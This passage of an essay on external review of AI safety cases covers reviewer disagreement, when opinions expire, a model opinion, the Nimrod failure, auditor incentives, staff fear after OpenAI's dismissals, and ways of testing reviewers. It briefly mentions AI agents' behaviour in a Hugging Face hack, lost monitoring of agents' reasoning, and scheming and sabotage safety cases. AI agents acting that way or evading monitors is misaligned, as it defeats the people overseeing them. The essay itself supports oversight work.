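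The team should next find out why the estimates differ. The reviewers who gave 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 might agree about the filter and the number of attackers but differ by a factor of 100 on how much the model helps. The team would then know which experiment to run next, which is more useful than any average of the estimates. If the reviewers instead disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, they have been answering different questions and should settle the definition first.

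Structured expert judgement is a more formal way to do this. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder to defer to a famous colleague. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as the experts, but copies of one model may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training. Whether the experts are people or models, the reviewer can first ask them questions with known answers, such as how many of last month's test requests got past the filter, and give less weight to those who do badly.

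If reviewers still disagree, those in the minority should be able to publish a separate opinion, as judges do. Some will reject a case that the majority accepts. Others will agree with the verdict for different reasons, which are useful to know. If two reviewers accept the specimen case because of the filter and a third only because few people have the skills to misuse the model, a hole in the filter would leave only the third with a reason to accept the case. A separate opinion should identify the exact step in dispute and what evidence would change the writer's mind. The majority should answer it in the same report.

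### When an opinion stops being valid

A favourable opinion on an AI system can become misleading within days because developers change models, filters and tools so often. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people can access it, and to lapse automatically if any of these changes materially. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. They admit that nobody agrees yet on how large a change has to be before a new review is necessary.

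A developer may want a reviewer's opinion to cover later models too. METR notes that Anthropic argued the assessment in its pilot sabotage report would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Extending an opinion this way can save reviewers from repeating work on a slightly altered model. But the developer will usually decide whether the next model falls within the scope, so the opinion should define that scope by measurements that an outsider can repeat.

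Numerical triggers need to allow for chance variation. Suppose the specimen developer assumes that its filter lets through 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and an independent tester sends it 5,000 new dangerous requests each month. If the assumption is right, about 5 will get through in an average month. A rule that the opinion lapses if more than 10 get through would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If the true rate were four times as high, the opinion would lapse in about 99% of months. A trigger of more than 5 would cause a false alarm in over a third of months, and people would soon learn to dismiss it.

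A reviewer should treat a change to the system differently from a new fact about the past. If the developer adds a web browser to its model in June, an opinion from March may have been right in March but no longer apply. If someone discovers in June that the developer's logs had left out ten successful trials, the opinion was unsound when the reviewer signed it. The IAASB requires auditors to respond if they learn of facts that might have changed their report if known at the time, though they have no duty to keep looking for them. A safety case reviewer who learns of such facts should correct or withdraw the published opinion, because letting it lapse would leave it on record as originally sound.

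Reviewers must also state in their opinion what happens to the model when the opinion lapses. Otherwise, customers will keep using the model until the next review, which amounts to "no ground to object". The developer could agree in advance to return to the last level of access that a valid opinion covered.

### Published reasons as precedent

No single review can settle what counts as an adequate safety case, but a series of published ones could narrow the question. *Lessons from External Review* favours open publication, even if some evidence has to stay confidential, partly because it would help the field develop better norms for reviewing. For this, later reviewers need to see how each verdict followed from the evidence, not just the verdict itself. The IAASB's test for audit files is a good one to borrow: an experienced auditor with no connection to the work should be able to understand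 what the team did, what it found, and the significant judgements it made. Auditors must also record how they dealt with evidence that contradicted their conclusion.

A review's reasoning about inferences transfers well to later cases. For example, METR's objection to the coarse answers in Anthropic's staff survey applies to any developer that uses such a survey. Definitions transfer too, and results are easier to compare when reviewers all count the same events as severe harm. But reviewers should never apply findings about one model's abilities to another model without new evidence.

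A later reviewer also has to notice when an earlier case differs from the current one, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent. For example, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 was supported partly by months of public use, and a developer that cited it in support of an unreleased model would lack that evidence.

Published opinions should guide later reviewers without binding them, since the best method available in 2026 may be useless for models released a year later. A reviewer who departs from an earlier opinion should put the reason on record. That record will be misleading if it includes only accepted cases, and developers have an obvious reason to publish acceptances and quietly withdraw cases that a reviewer is about to reject. To counter this, review groups could agree to publish at least the ground for every refusal, omitting the developer's name if the contract requires it. Comparing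 the opinions would also show how often different reviewers reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which Brundage and colleagues propose as a measure of quality.

### A model opinion on the specimen case

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They want the board to receive the full text and the public to receive a summary. The opinion can be short. The example here, signed by three reviewers, concerns the rewritten specimen case after the developer had extended its filter.

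- Question: Has the developer justified its determination that releasing this version to all paying customers, with the current filter, adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 100 people?
- Standard of review: The reviewers decided matters of fact and inference for themselves. They accepted the developer's forecasts where it had supported them with evidence. The burden of proof was on the developer.
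- Criteria: The developer chose the limit of 1 in 10,000, and no public body has approved it. Judging the release by its benefits, or by comparison with the earlier model, would not have led the reviewers to accept it on this evidence.
- Findings: The model sometimes completes the dangerous task when it does not refuse. The filter covers every route to the model (reasonable assurance, from tests of all routes). The developer's estimate of 1 in 15,000 follows from its assumptions, but the evidence supports anything from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100.
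- Doubts: The developer has not tested the model with the tools that customers will have. It has given no evidence against there being ten times as many capable attackers as it assumes, which alone would raise its estimate to 1 in 1,500.
- Verdict: Send back. The developer has not shown that the risk is within its limit, and the reviewers have not shown that it is above. The developer should measure how much the model helps skilled users who have those tools, and support its forecast of attackers. The reviewers would accept a trial with at most 0.5% of customers if the developer checks their identities and can cut off their access.
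- Separate opinion: One reviewer would reject the determination, because she considers a risk above the limit much more likely than not. Measurements showing that the model gives skilled users little help would change her mind.
- Expiry: The findings lapse after six months. They lapse earlier if the developer retrains the model, changes the filter, or adds a tool or a route, or if more than 10 of 5,000 new dangerous requests get past the filter. Any trial then stops until the reviewers have issued a new opinion.

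## How external reviews fail and how to notice

Reviewers can do the job badly and still publish an opinion as detailed as the model one above, since readers don't see the work behind it. Some failures leave signs that an outsider could spot in time. The best-documented example concerns a military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

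The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the report, as quoted in the London Review of Books.

Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, is scathing about QinetiQ. The company never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot pipe. The ministry's team then rated that risk "tolerable".

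Haddon-Cave also found that BAE deliberately hid from the ministry how many hazards were still open. But a reviewer who checked five hazards at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one open. That sample would probably have missed the fire hazard itself, which was number 73. A small sample is therefore useful for detecting unfinished work, but a reviewer can't rely on it to find the worst hazard.

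BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the fire, since most of the wreckage disappeared, but it doesn't explain why anyone approved a safety case with so many open hazards.

Some signs of failure were visible without opening the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the case existed. Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that rail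 auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But BAE's predecessor did not fit the permanent refuelling system, one of the three design flaws behind the fire, until about 1989, so the earlier flights could not show that the aircraft was safe with it. A reviewer of an AI model should be similarly careful with a record of safe use from before the latest update.

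One remedy is for reviewers to state which documents they read in full, which they sampled and which they never opened, which takes almost no effort. They should also choose some hazards themselves and trace each one from the document to the running system, which could take days per hazard. In the specimen case, the model refused in 260 of the 300 trials, so a reviewer who read even one transcript at random would have had an 87% chance of seeing a refusal.

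Haddon-Cave wanted shorter "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. AI developers already write their own cases, so the advice about operators is more useful to them. A reviewer can ask whether the staff who read the monitors' alerts have seen the safety case and recognise the system it describes. Other remedies were more expensive, such as a new independent Military Airworthiness Authority, which was among the 80 of 84 recommendations the government accepted, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009).

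### Reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays

Carelessness is enough to explain what QinetiQ did, but the credit rating agencies that graded bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis also had a reason to be lenient, because the banks that sold the bundles paid them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market of AI auditors would become lenient in the same way. In his account, if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once.

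Scholl is an independent policy analyst, and his article is an opinion piece that gives no figures for how often banks switched agencies. But switching reviewers can get an inadequate safety case approved even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80% chance of rejecting a particular inadequate case, independently of one another. A developer that tries them in turn and publishes the first approval has a 67% chance of getting one. A reviewer who left before reporting is a sign of this, so every published review should name any reviewers the developer engaged earlier for the same case.

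Defenders of the market model accept much of this. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes that the government license evaluators, but Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government certification too.

Losing a licence would end a verifier's business, so the threat is more serious than anything the rating agencies faced in Scholl's account. But the penalty could come just as late. Scholl also thinks customers would discipline verifiers less than in other markets. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection, but the buyer of an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier if other people would bear most of the harm.

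Current arrangements have some of these features. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic wrote on its blog that there was no settled system for funding evaluators, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

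Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe one possible pool. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to $10–50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderate-assurance audit at roughly $1 million, so even the lowest contribution would pay for about ten. The cost would be small for the companies, but they would lose the power to choose their assessors.

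Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that none grows dependent on one company. But new assessors may miss errors like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Another option is to assign reviewers at random, though Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. A lottery could still reward quality by giving reviewers who do better on skill tests a higher chance of selection, but somebody would have to run those tests.

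A reviewer's affiliations, like its funding, can be a reason to doubt it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members consider AI a threat to human survival. Such ties might make a reviewer too severe, and a pooled fund would not correct that. Reviewers should disclose affiliations as well as income, and a team could include people who start with different expectations about the risk.

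### When staff become afraid to talk to reviewers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

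Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that none of the three responded to interview requests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases further. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier statement, which said the three had mishandled information "outside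 established company procedures".

These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Someone can break a rule about sensitive information without giving away intellectual property, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more readily against people it found troublesome. Without seeing the messages or the rule, outsiders have no good way to judge the accounts.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not openly done so, since METR was one of the four groups it signed agreements with on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but wrote that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI instead describes the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House document.

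The agreements also don't show whether employees still speak freely. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their phones. Suppose five employees know of a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of telling a reviewer. The reviewer then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the reviewer's chance falls to 23%. The report will then probably list fewer problems, and readers may think the company has become safer.

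Reviewers can watch for this by recording how many employees they invited to talk and how many agreed, and by noting when a lawyer starts to answer questions that an engineer used to answer. The agreement with the developer can include some protection:

- The developer states in writing what employees may tell the reviewer.
- It informs the reviewer when a named contact leaves, and lets the reviewer interview that person.
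- Reviewers have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliate face sanctions, as Koivula and Tlaie propose.

The main drawback for the developer is that it has less control over its secrets. Disciplining an employee who really had leaked something would take longer, and a departing employee's grievance might colour what they told the reviewer. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since interviews are much less useful if the developer can punish people for candour without explaining why.

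Reviewers can also get access too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, a reviewer who first sees a model shortly before release can't establish what it did during training, and should not imply that a clean result does.

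### Too few reviewers for the work

METR's investigation of the hack shows what resources an external review may have. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days on site for an incident that lasted about a week and involved many agents.

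CNBC reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread commitments over years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from 8 employees to roughly 30 this year and raised $40 million, but its new employees may not be able to review a safety argument.

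Whether the sector is too small depends on how much review people want. Suppose a thorough review takes six people three months. Reviewing five developers twice a year would take 15 people working full time, which METR could nearly manage alone if it did little else. Reviewing eight releases a year from each developer would take 60 people, more than METR employs. Demand is about to rise. In September, California's governor signed one law that creates a framework for independent verification organizations and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors.

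Reviewers rarely say when they are overstretched, so every report should state how many person-days the work took and what the team would have examined with more time. When time is short, it is better to drop whole questions and say so than to answer all of them superficially, even though some claims then go unreviewed for another year.

Hiring reviewers quickly can create conflicts of interest. Many of the best candidates work at AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that such recruits may keep shares they cannot sell for some time. Consultancies have plenty of staff but also other business with the companies they would review. A body that licenses reviewers could require former employees to stay off reviews of their old company until they have sold their shares, though this would worsen the shortage of reviewers at first.

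### Whether competent reviewers agree

Even well-paid, well-staffed and independent reviewers may find different faults in the same safety case. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and some of it comes from research done for another purpose.

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for the logical fallacies that occur in real safety cases. Two of them separately read three cases, or the main diagrams from them. The cases covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a proposal to bury radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and European air traffic control as a whole. Each reader marked faulty reasoning and noted what was wrong with it, and then they combined their lists and agreed on which entries were fallacies.

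| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 (1 later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic control | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. Part of the gap in the first case arose because Reviewer A stopped marking a recurring faulty inference after the first few times, while Reviewer B marked every instance. But counting that inference only once makes the overlap even smaller, because both reviewers then found only 1 of 15 distinct problems.

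Both readers considered the waste case the most convincing of the three, and that agreement may matter more than the differences in the faults they listed. Two reviewers might find very different faults and still rank safety cases in the same order. Two readers and three cases are far too few to establish this, and Greenwell and colleagues did not design the exercise to measure agreement.

A more recent comparison concerns doubts rather than fallacies. Two safety experts had scored defeaters that a language model wrote for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for how well it stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured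 their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. The experts scored the reasons behind 75 defeaters about cruise control and gave the same score 42 times, or 56%. Two people assigning the same mix of scores at random would have agreed about 57% of the time, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The other five kappa values ranged from 0.147 to 0.442.

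The low kappa may overstate how much the experts disagreed, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are the same, and both experts gave most of the reasons the top score. They were also judging how well each defeater was written, not whether it would make the safety case fail. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on defeaters the experts had agreed on, to make the scoring more consistent. This could work, but if the experts shared a blind spot, the software would probably learn it too.

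Reviewers can find what each has missed by talking to one another. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one of 19 practitioners said that the best source of confidence was a big open discussion between several reviewers and the people who wrote the case. But once reviewers have talked, their agreement no longer shows that they would have reached the same answer alone.

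### Testing the reviewers

In a duplicate review, two teams examine the same safety case without contact and then compare results. Comparing their lists of faults gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. In a safety case for European air traffic control, Reviewer A found 10 fallacies and Reviewer B found 8, including 4 of A's 10. If B found the same 40% of all the fallacies, the total was 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they would have missed 6. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

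Teams should compare verdicts as well as faults, and correct for chance agreement. If two teams each accept 90% of cases, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17. Duplicate reviews measure consistency rather than accuracy, because two lenient teams can agree perfectly while both are wrong.

Planting errors in a safety case measures reviewers' accuracy more directly. Someone who knows the system inserts faults into an old safety case and gives it to reviewers, who are told that it may contain planted faults but not where. One fault could repeat the specimen developer's mistake of recording refusals as failed attempts. Another could repeat the mistake in the Nimrod safety case by marking a serious hazard as resolved with no evidence in the file. Some copies should contain no planted faults, so that the test also catches reviewers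 who object to everything.

A test of whether reviewers catch planted errors needs a fairly large number of them. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Finding 40 of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%. The test should also include many kinds of error, because a reviewer who is good at spotting a miscounted trial may be poor at noticing that the safety case omits a whole route to harm.

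Neither METR's reviews of Anthropic nor the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case reports a test of this sort. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the two reviewers who searched for defeaters examined separate branches of the argument, so nobody can tell whether they would have found the same faults independently. Published reviews therefore don't show whether a typical reviewer's error rate is closer to 15% or 40%, the two figures that led to different advice on how far to defer to developers.

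A second team roughly doubles the cost of a review, so it would be sensible to duplicate only a few reviews, chosen at random, after the first team has finished. Planting errors takes less money but more expertise, since only people who know a system well can write mistakes that look natural, and developers and reviewers already compete to hire them. A licensing body could save effort by building one set of altered cases for all applicants. It would have to replace the cases regularly, because reviewers who had seen the answers could pass without skill.
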